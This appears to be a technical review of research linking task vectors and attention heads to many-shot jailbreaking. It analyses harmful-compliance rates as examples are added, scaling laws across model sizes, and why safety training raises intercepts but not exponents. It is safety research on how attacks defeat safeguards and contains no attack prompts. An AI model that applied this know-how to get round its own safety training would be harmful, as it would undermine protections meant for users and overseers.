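When Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of recognition heads in Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels, as if the model were guessing among them. Disabling induction heads reduced accuracy sharply and had much the same effect as disabling recognition heads.

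Two differences in method probably explain the conflict. When Yang and colleagues removed induction heads, they included those that also scored high for recognition, and they found considerable overlap between the two kinds of head. The studies also used different tasks. In a classification prompt, the right answer is one of the labels in the examples, so a head that copies labels is useful. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as antonyms, call for a word that is not in the prompt.

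The type of task also affected which vectors worked best. For classification without examples, a vector from the recognition heads restored roughly the accuracy that models reach with examples, while one from the learning heads restored much less. When the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, another language model rated the results from learning-head vectors highest. Different heads may therefore carry different types of task, and replying to a harmful request is more like writing a review than choosing between two labels.

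### Mappings that one vector cannot express

One vector might also be too simple for some tasks that a model can learn from examples. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derive this for a simplified transformer with linear attention. If the examples have inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the blended example has the input x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and the output ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ, with weights βᵢ that the model learns. Its prediction for a new input x is then proportional to

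ȳ (x̄ᵀx)

The term in brackets is a single number, so the prediction is always a multiple of ȳ. The map from inputs to outputs therefore has rank one.

Such a map can't swap two arbitrary vectors. If it turns x into y and y into x, both are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map twice returns x, so c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case letters to lower within the same prompt. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with ten examples.

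| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to Spanish | 92% | 88% | 64% | 43% |

With the vector for the two-way letter task, the model usually gave the right letter but could not select the correct case. The theory allows two exceptions, y = x and y = −x. Dong and colleagues match the first to copying, where the vector reached 98%, and the second to antonyms, where it reached 73%, compared with 83% when the prompt contained examples. The antonym task is therefore unusually well suited to a single vector.

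The results fit the prediction, but the theory is too restrictive to fully explain them. If every output had to be a multiple of the same ȳ, a single task vector could not produce both "Paris" and "Tokyo", yet in real models it easily does. Real models presumably use the vector to retrieve knowledge stored in their weights, and the simplified transformer has no such knowledge. The failures may instead occur because the correct direction differs between inputs, and one vector averaged over both directions does little to indicate which applies. The model also did poorly on some of the tasks when given ordinary examples, so the vector cannot account for all of the failures.

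Using several task vectors works slightly better than using one. Dong and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA four examples and replaced the representation of every arrow in the prompt with a task vector. Accuracy on the two-way tasks was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% when they replaced only the last arrow and 67.2% with the examples alone.

### Where in the prompt the vector appears

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that a task vector forms at particular tokens rather than building up steadily as a model reads more examples, so a researcher has to record it at the right token. They studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, using prompts in which "Q:" precedes each input and "A:" each answer. A vector from the colon just before the answer allowed the model to perform the task without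 examples, while vectors from the letters "Q" and "A", the line break and the other colon almost never did.

Information about the task was still present at all these tokens. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt showed from the activations at one token, and the classifiers were right nearly every time. Activations can therefore reveal the task even where putting them into another run would not make the model perform it. This information may be enough to monitor a model, even if it does not cause the behaviour.

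At the colon before the answer, the vectors improved for 12 of the 14 tasks as the number of examples rose from 0 to 32. The other two tasks were to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models learned to do this from examples, but the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy even with 32 examples. Qwen3 models had the same difficulty. By the definition in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, no task vector had formed for either task. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may spread over several tokens or layers. Their method inserted one vector at one token in one layer, so it could not have recovered results spread in this way.

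A single vector can also be insufficient for longer answers. In some prompts, each answer had several parts with different tasks, such as an antonym followed by a translation, and the vector from the colon supported only the first part. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas between the parts, shortly before the model needed them, but inserting only these representations did not fully restore the later answers. When the whole answer repeated one task or rearranged a list, a single vector was sometimes enough.

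Adding a function vector once, before a reply of several paragraphs, may or may not be enough, depending on whether the model treats the reply as one task or as a series of tasks. Todd and colleagues succeeded with function vectors in ordinary sentences, but they added the vector again at every new token, so their results do not show that adding it once would have been enough.

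## Many-shot jailbreaking across numbers of examples and model sizes

A successful many-shot jailbreak also produces replies of several paragraphs. Anil and colleagues studied such replies mostly by measuring the models' behavior. They counted how often models complied and measured how probable particular harmful answers became, with between one and a few hundred examples in the prompt. They repeated some of the measurements on models of different sizes, so their results provide direct evidence on whether larger models are easier to influence in this way. Every model they tested dates from 2023 or earlier.

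### Three kinds of unwanted behaviour

The first kind was compliance with requests that AI companies' usage policies forbid. A language model wrote about 10,000 such requests, and the results cover four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The researchers counted harmful replies by prompting Claude 2.0 to distinguish them from refusals. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled replies.

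In the second kind, the model saw examples that displayed a personality trait such as psychopathy or narcissism, then answered yes-or-no questions that test for that trait. In the third, the researchers used 568 ordinary questions, for instance about Cantonese opera, and the unwanted behaviour was insulting the person asking.

These tests make different demands on a model. A yes-or-no answer is about as short as the answers in the experiments on task vectors. A harmful reply can be hundreds of tokens long and draws on knowledge from pretraining. An insulting reply mainly requires a change of tone, since the question is harmless.

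Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half of the time after about 8 examples, but passed 90% only after 256. On the psychopathy questions, Anil and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. All five gave the psychopathic answer almost every time once the prompt contained about 128 examples. Mistral 7B has a tenth as many weights as Llama 2, but this test can't show which of them is more susceptible because every model ended up near 100%.

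### From one example to 205

For the forbidden requests, the table gives the percentage of harmful replies from Claude 2.0.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
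| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/256, so each was probably calculated from 256 replies. In that case, 0.4% is a single harmful reply, and the rates up to eight shots are hard to distinguish from zero. The standard error in the last row is about three percentage points, so the small rise for discrimination between 128 and 205 shots could be chance. The differences between most of the categories are too large to be chance.

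Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in these rates, even with their longest prompts. They also say the method works consistently at 256 shots. That holds for the personality questions and the insults, but it is too strong for the forbidden requests, where between 27% and 61% of the replies at 205 shots were still not harmful. These results are for prompts without an added warning. Adding one sharply lowered the method's success rates.

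A separate part of the team repeated the test with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies in 31% of cases. The most successful of the other methods in the published HarmBench results had reached 2% on the same model. The replication confirms that the effect is real, but the rate depends a good deal on the choice of requests, since the average over the four categories in the original test was 46% at 128 shots.

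### Topics absent from the examples

The behaviour also spread to topics the examples did not cover. In most categories, harmful replies were less common than when the examples matched the topic of the final request, but they still became more common as the number of examples grew.

An induction head would have trouble producing this result. It could copy the opening words of a compliant reply or the format of a numbered list, but not the substance of an answer on a new topic, because the examples don't contain it. Something more general must carry over from the examples, perhaps a representation of "answer whatever the user asks", which a task vector could hold.

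The transfer could come from such a vector, or the examples might only weaken the refusal, so that the model answers the request as it would have before safety training. The harmful-reply rates are compatible with both explanations.

### A power law in the number of shots

The negative log-likelihood of given harmful answers also registers changes in the first few rows of the table, where almost every reply is a refusal. For all three kinds of behaviour, Anil and colleagues found that its average followed a power law in the number of shots n:

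NLL = C n^(−α) + K

The exponent α determines how fast the curve falls. Doubling the number of shots multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), which is about 0.84 if α is 0.25 and 0.71 if it is 0.5. K is the level that the curve approaches with unlimited examples. If K is zero, taking logarithms gives

ln NLL = ln C − α ln n

so the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The intercept of this line is ln C, and its slope is −α.

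Anil and colleagues interpret the intercept as the model's tendency to misbehave with no examples. But the formula goes to infinity at n = 0, so C is strictly the negative log-likelihood at one shot when K is zero. This makes little difference when comparing long prompts, but it means the power law cannot be right for very short ones.

The negative log-likelihood also has to be interpreted differently for short and long answers. For the personality questions it fell far below 1, so the malign answer became nearly certain. For the forbidden requests it was still in the hundreds at 64 shots, although up to 37% of replies were harmful at that point. Most of the total for a long answer comes from the many ways of wording it. A modest relative fall can therefore accompany a large change in behaviour, and the law for long answers does not directly give a rate of compliance.

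The harmless tasks that produced curves of the same form were six sets of questions, including TriviaQA. The researchers tested them on the pretrained model from which they had made Claude 2.0. That model had no safety training, while the models tested for unwanted behaviour did. The shared form is more interesting because it appears despite this difference.

The likeness counts for less if other formulas describe the curves equally well, and they seem to. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted four formulas to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. Besides the power law, they tried a bounded version that Anil and colleagues propose in an appendix:

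NLL = C (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K

The second formula levels off when n is much smaller than the constant n₀ and approaches a power law when n is much larger. The third is a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The fourth treats the model as an ideal Bayesian learner, which gives more weight to a possible task each time an example fits it.

Arora and colleagues measured each fit's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. Averaged over six sets of questions, this error was 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.3% for the Bayesian one, 16.4% for the bounded law and 16.8% for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

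All four formulas did poorly on the one set of harmful requests. For Gemma 2B, the typical error was larger than the average probability. The best fit on this set, for Llama 3.1 8B, had an error of 19%, about the same as the worst fit on any of the other five sets. The researchers measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase that all the example answers shared, so copying could account for part of the rise in that probability.

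Anil and colleagues hope to use the law to forecast how long a prompt must be for a jailbreak to succeed, which requires a formula that extrapolates from a few examples to many. Arora and colleagues tested extrapolation on small transformers trained on artificial data, fitting each formula to the first 5% of the points and checking it on the rest. The average error was 4.9% for the Bayesian law, 6.2% for the power law and 11.4% for the bounded law. The bounded law had fitted the complete curves slightly better than the other two, so a good fit to the whole curve is evidently a poor guide to how well a formula will forecast. When they used the first 10% of the points, the power law extrapolated best in the three deepest of the five models.

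### Larger exponents in the Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues compared five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted a separate power law to each. Larger models had larger exponents, meaning they learned the unwanted behaviour faster. They also tended to need fewer examples for the attack to reach a given probability of success.

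A difference in exponents matters a great deal at long prompt lengths. With K = 0, the number of shots needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a target L is

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Suppose C is four times the target. A model with α = 0.25 needs 4⁴ = 256 shots, while one with α = 0.5 needs 4² = 16. Both models have the same C, so the difference comes entirely from how fast they learn.

The exponent also affects how much protection a model gains from a higher C. Doubling C multiplies the required number of shots by 2^(1/α), which is 16 if α is 0.25 but only 4 if it is 0.5. Since ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly raised C and left α largely unchanged, the same increase in C would protect a large model less than a small one.

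The published evidence for the size trend is thin. Anil and colleagues label the models only as "tiny", "small", "medium", "large" and "huge", so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much the exponent grows with a tenfold increase in weights. They plot the curves without printing the fitted exponents. They also omit error bars, explaining that they preferred to use their computing budget for more datasets. They refer to an appendix for results on insults, but its size comparisons cover only psychopathy and two harmless tasks. They claim only that larger models learn faster from examples "on many tasks" and that the jailbreak is "often" more effective on them.

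The comparison also doesn't completely isolate the effect of size. The models come from the same family and had the same type of training, but the paper doesn't establish that safety training was equally effective in each. If it was less effective in the larger models for reasons unrelated to in-context learning, that could also make their curves differ from those of the smaller models.

### A law with the same exponent at every size

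The appendix contains a different result. It concerns an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. For two harmless tasks, Anil and colleagues found that a single formula described all the sizes at once:

NLL(n, N) = A (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + B (1 + N/N₀)^(−β)

where N is the number of weights and the other letters are constants to be fitted. They call it a double scaling law. The first term depends only on the number of shots and the second only on size. The exponent α is therefore the same in every model, and a larger N simply lowers the whole curve. Six constants cover four models, where separate bounded laws would need sixteen, so the good fit is a stronger result than it would be for a more flexible formula.

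The two tasks were TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On both, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given negative log-likelihood. Under the double scaling law, this is because they started out better at the task. Each additional example lowered the negative log-likelihood by the same amount in all the models.

The next table shows how these accounts differ, using the simple power law with made-up constants and C = 4. The middle column represents a large model. The column to its left is a small model with a lower exponent, and the column to its right is a small model with the large model's exponent but a higher K.

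| Shots | Small model, α = 0.25, K = 0 | Large model, α = 0.5, K = 0 | Small model, α = 0.5, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

If size changes the exponent, the two models start at the same negative log-likelihood, and the large one needs far fewer examples to reach 1. If size changes K, the gap between them is always 1, and the small model never reaches 1 however many examples it sees.

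The accounts also give different predictions for models larger than those tested. If the exponent kept growing with size, ever shorter prompts would be enough. With α = 1, the example above would take only four shots. Under the double scaling law, the second term shrinks towards zero as N increases, so further growth makes less and less difference. For harmful behaviour, K may not fall with size. A larger model is more likely to answer a mathematics question correctly, but it is not necessarily more inclined to give a harmful answer, particularly after safety training.

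The two patterns are easy to confuse. In the last column of the table, the value falls by a factor of four, from 5 at 1 shot to 1.25 at 256 shots. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes has an exponent of 0.25, although the true exponent is 0.5. The error is visible only in the middle row, where the line would pass through 2.5 but the actual value is 2. A researcher who fits straight lines to models with different values of K will conclude that those with a higher K learn more slowly. Anil and colleagues include K in their general formula, but without the fitted values for the Claude 2.0 models, readers cannot check how much it affects the comparison.

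The double scaling law failed on the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three tasks in the appendix that tested an unwanted behaviour. The evidence for a constant exponent therefore comes entirely from harmless tasks. The failure is consistent with larger models learning bad behaviour faster, but it doesn't establish this, because Anil and colleagues don't describe how the predictions went wrong. The law could also have failed because the starting level on these questions changes irregularly with model size.

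### Later comparisons

Arora and colleagues could have tested the claim over a wider range, from 1 to 405 billion weights, but they report errors of fit rather than exponents for each model size. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. Their prompts were up to 128,000 tokens long, nearly twice as long as the longest that Anil and colleagues used. They counted harmful replies to 50 requests, after excluding any that the models would answer without examples.

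In most of the models, the rate of harmful replies rose, fell and rose again as the prompt grew. Kim and colleagues also compared many short examples with fewer long ones that filled the same number of tokens, and found that the length of the prompt mattered more than the number or content of the examples. Larger Llama models were more vulnerable in one group of tests, but overall, vulnerability did not vary consistently with model size.

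This seriously challenges the earlier interpretation. Anil and colleagues made the prompt longer as they added examples, so a general weakening of safety training in long prompts could have contributed to their curves. Kim and colleagues therefore suspect that something other than in-context learning is involved. Unlike Anil and colleagues, they also found no consistent benefit from examples on varied topics, and they suggest that the difference may come from their use of existing public datasets.

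There are reasons not to treat the newer results as a refutation. The prompts included an instruction as well as examples, and the choice of instruction changed the results considerably. Meta had also reported training Llama 3.1 to withstand many-shot jailbreaking, so the model's response to harmful examples may be unusual. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, harmful examples led to more harmful replies than harmless examples did, as expected. Finally, compliance rates cannot be converted into exponents. A brief search found no more recent many-shot comparison across model sizes.

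*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), which studied a jailbreak other than many-shot prompting, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It compared success rates for twelve models with and without the attack. Larger models look much safer when judged by the success rate with the attack. In the Qwen2.5 family, that rate was 70.8% at 0.5 billion weights, 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion.

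Small and large models look about equally susceptible when measured by the change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The attack raised the log-odds by between 1.7 and 2.9 in every model, averaging 2.3 for small models and 2.0 for large ones. An increase of 2.0 takes a rate of 12% to about 50%, but a rate of 2% only to about 13%. The larger models differed mainly in starting from a lower rate. Many-shot jailbreaking may behave differently, but any comparison of sizes still has to separate a model's starting rate from its response to the examples.

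### Why averaging could produce a power law

Anil and colleagues also proposed a toy model to explain why a power law appears. It simplifies the earlier findings on task vectors. The transformer's first layers gather the information in each example at that example's last token. A single attention head in a middle layer then averages this information over all the examples. The remaining layers combine the average with the final question to produce an answer.

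Let vᵢ be the vector that the head would output if it attended only to example i. With n examples and equal attention to each, its output is

v̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

For the capitals task, each pair of a country and its capital would contribute a slightly different vector vᵢ, and the average v̄ would approach a general vector for "give the capital". This limit, μ, is the expected value of vᵢ over all possible examples, and the covariance matrix V describes how the individual vectors vary around it. If the n examples are independent draws, the error d = v̄ − μ has mean zero and covariance V/n, so adding examples makes the error smaller while μ stays the same.

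Now let x stand for the final question and f(x + v̄) for the probability of the answer in question. As long as d is small, a Taylor expansion around x + μ gives

f(x + μ + d) ≈ f(x + μ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀH d

where g contains the first derivatives of f at that point and H the second derivatives. Averaged over many random prompts, the term gᵀd disappears, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The last term does not, since it depends on the square of the error. The average of dᵀH d is the trace of HV (the sum of the entries on its diagonal) divided by n, so

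E[f(x + v̄)] ≈ f(x + μ) + tr(HV) / (2n)

The expected gap between the probability and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Anil and colleagues leave out the factor ½ in their derivation, which changes the size of the gap but not how it depends on n.

Suppose the limiting probability is 0.8 and tr(HV) is −0.8. The expected probability is then 0.7 after 4 examples, 0.775 after 16 and about 0.794 after 64. If tr(HV) were positive, random variation would raise the probability on average, and the expected probability would fall towards its limit as the number of examples grew.

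The same expansion works for −ln f, provided the limiting probability is above zero, and gives K + C/n, a power law with an exponent of exactly 1. K is the negative log-likelihood the model would reach with a perfect estimate of μ.

A second route leads to the same exponent. Attention heads usually give some weight to the token that marks the start of the text, and this weight matters less as the number of examples grows. If it is w times the weight of one example, and the start token contributes the vector v₀, the average output differs from μ by

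(v₀ − μ) / (1 + n/w)

This, too, falls as 1/n once n is well above w.

Arora and colleagues argue that the toy model cannot describe the real mechanism because it predicts only a pure power law, whereas formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. This objection works against the first route, whose expansion breaks down when there are few examples. It is less convincing against the second, because the expression above has the form of the bounded law with α = 1 and n₀ = w, and it stays finite at n = 0. Most of the differences in fit on real models were also not significant.

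A more basic problem is that the toy model's exponent is always 1, so it can't increase with model size, as the claim about larger models requires, or differ between tasks. The model's assumptions may explain this. In a real transformer, the activations at the fifth example depend on the first four, so the vectors are not independent, and correlated errors can cancel more slowly. Many heads also contribute to a task vector, and they don't necessarily attend equally to all the examples.

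Anil and colleagues left testing their toy model to future work. One could start by recording the output of function-vector heads on many random prompts of each length. If the toy model is right, then as the number of examples n grows, the average output should stay nearly the same and the output's variation between prompts should shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the average keeps moving towards a new direction, the examples are doing more than reducing noise.

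### Evidence from inside the model

The paper's only measurement of a model's internal activations concerns the labels that mark who is speaking in a conversation. Anil and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations at the assistant's label and those at the user's over 1,000 ordinary conversations, which gave them a direction in the residual stream that separates the two roles. They then replaced the labels in 100 other conversations with unrelated words and measured how closely the activations at those words aligned with the direction in layer 27 of 60.

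Over the first few exchanges, the activations at each new word moved towards the role it stood for. When the conversation began with the assistant instead of the user, the two roles were reversed at first, but the model still corrected them as the conversation went on. The activations at the original labels hardly changed over the same text.

This shows that repeated examples can change how a model represents a particular token, and that researchers can observe the change as it happens. It is not direct evidence about refusals, because the conversations were ordinary and the direction separates speakers, not harmful and harmless behaviour. The researchers also did not alter the activations to test whether the model's answers would change. The measurement is a useful precedent for monitoring a model, but it does not show whether a task vector causes a many-shot jailbreak.

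Disabling function-vector heads during a many-shot jailbreak would be a more direct test, but a brief search found no study that does this. The nearest experiments disable heads chosen in other ways. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), setting the output of selected heads to zero reduced compliance with jailbreaks while mostly preserving harmless behaviour. Scaling the output of important heads up or down had only weak and inconsistent effects. The heads were selected using measures such as how much the size of their output changed, which do not identify function-vector heads.

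*ASGuard* (2025) also studies a different kind of jailbreak. Disabling the heads that an analysis of the model's circuits had linked to the jailbreak reduced its success rate by 4 to 13%, while disabling the same number of random heads changed it by 1 to 2%. Particular heads seem to matter for some jailbreaks, but the modest reduction suggests that much of the behaviour depends on other parts of the model.

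Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper, close to the averaging head's position in the toy model. For the missing experiment, one could repeat their ablations on many-shot prompts and plot the negative log-likelihood against the number of shots for harmful and harmless examples. If function-vector heads are responsible for the unwanted behaviour, disabling them should flatten the harmful curve. If disabling them only raises the curve by a constant amount, the model is still learning from the examples in some other way.

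## What safety training changes, and what it leaves in place

Safety training, like ablation, can either raise a curve of harmful behaviour by moving its starting point (the intercept) or flatten it by slowing its rate of fall (the exponent). Anil and colleagues looked for both effects by fitting a new power law at several points during the training of Anthropic's models.

The first experiments used standard training on conversations, with no many-shot prompts added. The intercept for insulting answers rose during both supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning. For deceptive answers, the paper plots only reinforcement learning, during which the intercept also rose. The exponent did not fall in any of the three cases.

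One of the paper's captions describes the intercept as decreasing, but the main text and the plots show it increasing. The plots' vertical axis is negative log-likelihood, so a higher intercept means that the harmful answer starts out less likely. The caption probably refers to the starting probability of a harmful answer, which did fall.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in general, concentrating probability on the answers it already rates most likely. This raises the negative log-likelihood of every other answer, harmful or not. To see how much this could explain, Anil and colleagues recalculated Claude 2.0's curve for insults at six temperatures. A model divides its raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The best temperature lowered the intercept only slightly compared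 with how much it had risen during reinforcement learning, so general confidence is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise.

The floor of the power law, the level that the curve approaches with unlimited examples, did not shift significantly either. Anil and colleagues consider a defence effective in the long run only if it lowers the exponent or raises the floor. A higher intercept only lengthens the prompt an attack needs, which may be enough to protect a model with a short context window.

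### Training on many-shot prompts

Standard training might leave the exponent unchanged only because it includes no many-shot prompts. Anil and colleagues therefore built a training set of such prompts, each with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, which gives eight combinations. In all eight, the model was trained to give a harmless answer. They wanted it to answer well whatever examples came before the final question, without losing its ability to use long prompts.

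In tests with up to 30 examples, the intercept for harmful answers rose as supervised fine-tuning went on, while the exponent hardly changed. Training on short many-shot prompts had made the model safer when a prompt contained few examples, but each further example still had about the same effect as before.

Reinforcement learning gave much the same result. The researchers took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family that had not yet gone through its usual reinforcement learning, and replaced the standard safety prompts in the training mix with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples. A second model, which scored the answers, penalised harmful ones. The intercept rose again and the exponent did not change. Raising the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of the mix made no qualitative difference.

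Before the supervised training, harmless examples in the prompt made harmless answers more likely. As a side effect of enough training, they no longer did, and the exponent of that curve approached zero. The model might have become worse at learning from examples, or it might have absorbed the style of the harmless answers so thoroughly that further examples made no difference. Anil and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the fact that harmful examples still worked supports it.

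During reinforcement learning, by contrast, the harmless reference answers became less likely. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style had shifted away from the style of those answers, because the training mix also rewarded general helpfulness. This is plausible, but the same shift could also have made the harmful reference answers less likely, since another model wrote them. Part of the main result, the higher intercept, may therefore reflect a change in style rather than a weaker tendency to give harmful answers.

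### Tasks, priors and likelihoods

The Bayesian scaling law of Arora and colleagues could explain why the starting probability falls while the rate of learning stays the same. It treats a language model as if it had a fixed set of tasks and used the examples to infer which one the prompt shows. Each task Tₘ has a prior ρₘ, which is its weight before any examples, and a likelihood, which is the probability of a particular example under that task.

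Suppose a prompt contains "France → Paris". This fits "give the capital" and "give the largest city" equally well, so it does nothing to decide between them. "Australia → Canberra" has a high likelihood under the first task and a low one under the second, so it shifts weight to the first. Bayes' theorem gives the weight of each task after a set of examples D:

p(Tₘ | D) = p(D | Tₘ) ρₘ / Σⱼ p(D | Tⱼ) ρⱼ

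This new weight is the posterior. The model's next answer is then an average of what the tasks would predict, weighted by their posteriors.

To turn this into a curve, Arora and colleagues assume that all the examples are alike, so that task m gives each of them the same probability Pₘ. After n examples, its weight is proportional to ρₘPₘⁿ. Real examples differ in how informative they are, and a model reads them token by token, so the formula multiplies n by an efficiency coefficient K, estimated from the data. (The floor of the power law has the same letter. From here on, K means efficiency.) With two tasks, the probability of the next answer is

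p(n) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

The plus sign marks the task the examples come from, which in a jailbreak is the harmful behaviour. The minus sign marks the alternative, such as refusing. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities, under each task, of the kind of answer in the examples.

The formula is easier to follow through the odds between the tasks:

posterior odds = (ρ₊ / ρ₋) × (P₊ / P₋)^(Kn)

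The first factor is where the model starts, and the second is what the examples contribute. If the harmful behaviour has a very low prior, the curve starts close to P₋. With enough examples, the odds become so large that p(n) approaches P₊, the ceiling of the curve. The prior determines how many examples it takes before the curve rises, and K determines how steeply it rises.

### What a hundredfold lower prior achieves

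Suppose the harmful behaviour makes each example twice as likely as the alternative does, and K is 0.1. Ten examples then double the odds of the harmful behaviour. If the prior is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about 6.6 doublings, or 66 examples. If safety training lowers the prior to 0.01%, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and become even after about 133 examples. Making the prior a hundred times lower therefore only doubles the number of examples the attack needs.

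The table shows the posterior weight of the harmful behaviour in this example, and also what happens if K is twice as high.

| Shots | Prior 1%, K = 0.1 | Prior 0.01%, K = 0.1 | Prior 0.01%, K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 32 | 8.5% | 0.09% | 0.84% |
| 64 | 46% | 0.84% | 42% |
| 128 | 98.6% | 42% | 99.98% |

Doubling K halves the number of shots needed to sway the model for any prior, here to about 33 for the higher prior and 66 for the lower. So a model with the lower prior and the higher K is about as easy to sway as one with the higher prior and the lower K. If larger models learn faster from examples, they would need far lower priors to be equally safe at a given prompt length.

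A likelihood ratio of 2 is low for a model that refuses reliably, because such a model gives harmful answers almost no probability. But the odds depend on both the ratio and K, so a ratio of 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) with a K of 0.01 would produce the same odds.

The doubling is also specific to this starting point. Each hundredfold cut in the prior adds the same 66 shots, so a second cut would raise the number from 133 to 199. Safety training that changes only the prior raises the number of shots needed by a fixed amount each time it reduces the prior by the same factor.

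The power law predicts more protection from such training than the Bayesian law does. If training lowers a short harmful answer's probability after one example from 1% to 0.01%, the answer's negative log-likelihood doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. With a floor of zero, the number of shots needed grows by the same factors as in the earlier calculation, 4 for an exponent of 0.5 and 16 for 0.25, compared with 2 in the Bayesian example. The two laws can fit the same measurements about equally well and still give considerably different estimates of how much protection a given amount of training provides.

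The Bayesian account can also explain why harmless examples stopped helping. If training has raised the prior probability of the harmless behaviour to 99.9%, harmless examples in the prompt can raise it by at most 0.1 percentage points, while harmful examples can still reduce it to almost zero. A model would show this asymmetry even if its ability to learn from examples were fully intact.

### Fine-tuning on artificial languages

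Testing whether training changes only the priors requires a model whose tasks and priors are known. So Arora and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on GINC, an artificial dataset that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues designed to study in-context learning. Its text comes from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Each process serves as one task. A prompt consisted of short runs of symbols from one process, and the transformer had to predict the last symbol of each run.

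All five processes supplied equal amounts of training text, so an ideal learner should give them equal priors. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which is some evidence that the parameters measure what they are named for. K was higher when runs were longer and so contained more information.

Arora and colleagues then imitated safety training by fine-tuning each transformer on text from just one process. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior moved abruptly to that process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. The likelihoods, which represent what the model has learned about each process, began to change after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size.

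If the same held for large language models, developers would have to increase safety training along with model size to keep the prior of harmful behaviour equally low. But the evidence comes from transformers with 3 to 16 layers and at most 114 million parameters, and comparisons between model sizes are easily distorted. In a first version of the experiment, every model made the same number of passes through the pretraining data. This left the small models badly undertrained, and fine-tuning changed their likelihoods much faster than those of the larger models. When Arora and colleagues gave all sizes the same amount of computation, most of this difference in speed disappeared, but the difference in priors remained.

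A second fine-tuning method, direct preference optimisation, had broader effects. It trains a model on pairs of texts to widen the gap in probability between the preferred text and the other. In these experiments it changed the likelihoods of all five processes, and even lowered that of the favoured one. Developers also use this method for safety training, so it cannot be true in general that safety training only adjusts priors.

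The law also becomes less accurate as training goes on. Its typical error was between 3% and 5% of the average probability with the least supervised fine-tuning, and about 11% in every model with the most. The other three formulas did no better, so none of the four describes a heavily fine-tuned model as well as one with little fine-tuning. Estimates of the prior and of K are least reliable for the models with the most training, which are the ones that matter for safety.

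The law's advantage in forecasting from the first 5% of a curve is also narrow, because all four formulas had nearly the same error once half of the curve was available.

### One model before and after tuning

No formula was clearly best on the seven released Gemma and Llama models. The Bayesian law did slightly better overall than the bounded power law, but only because of Gemma 7B. The bounded law fitted each of the other six models better. The difference on Gemma 7B came from the harmful requests, which both laws fitted badly, with errors of 42% for the Bayesian law and 58% for the bounded law.

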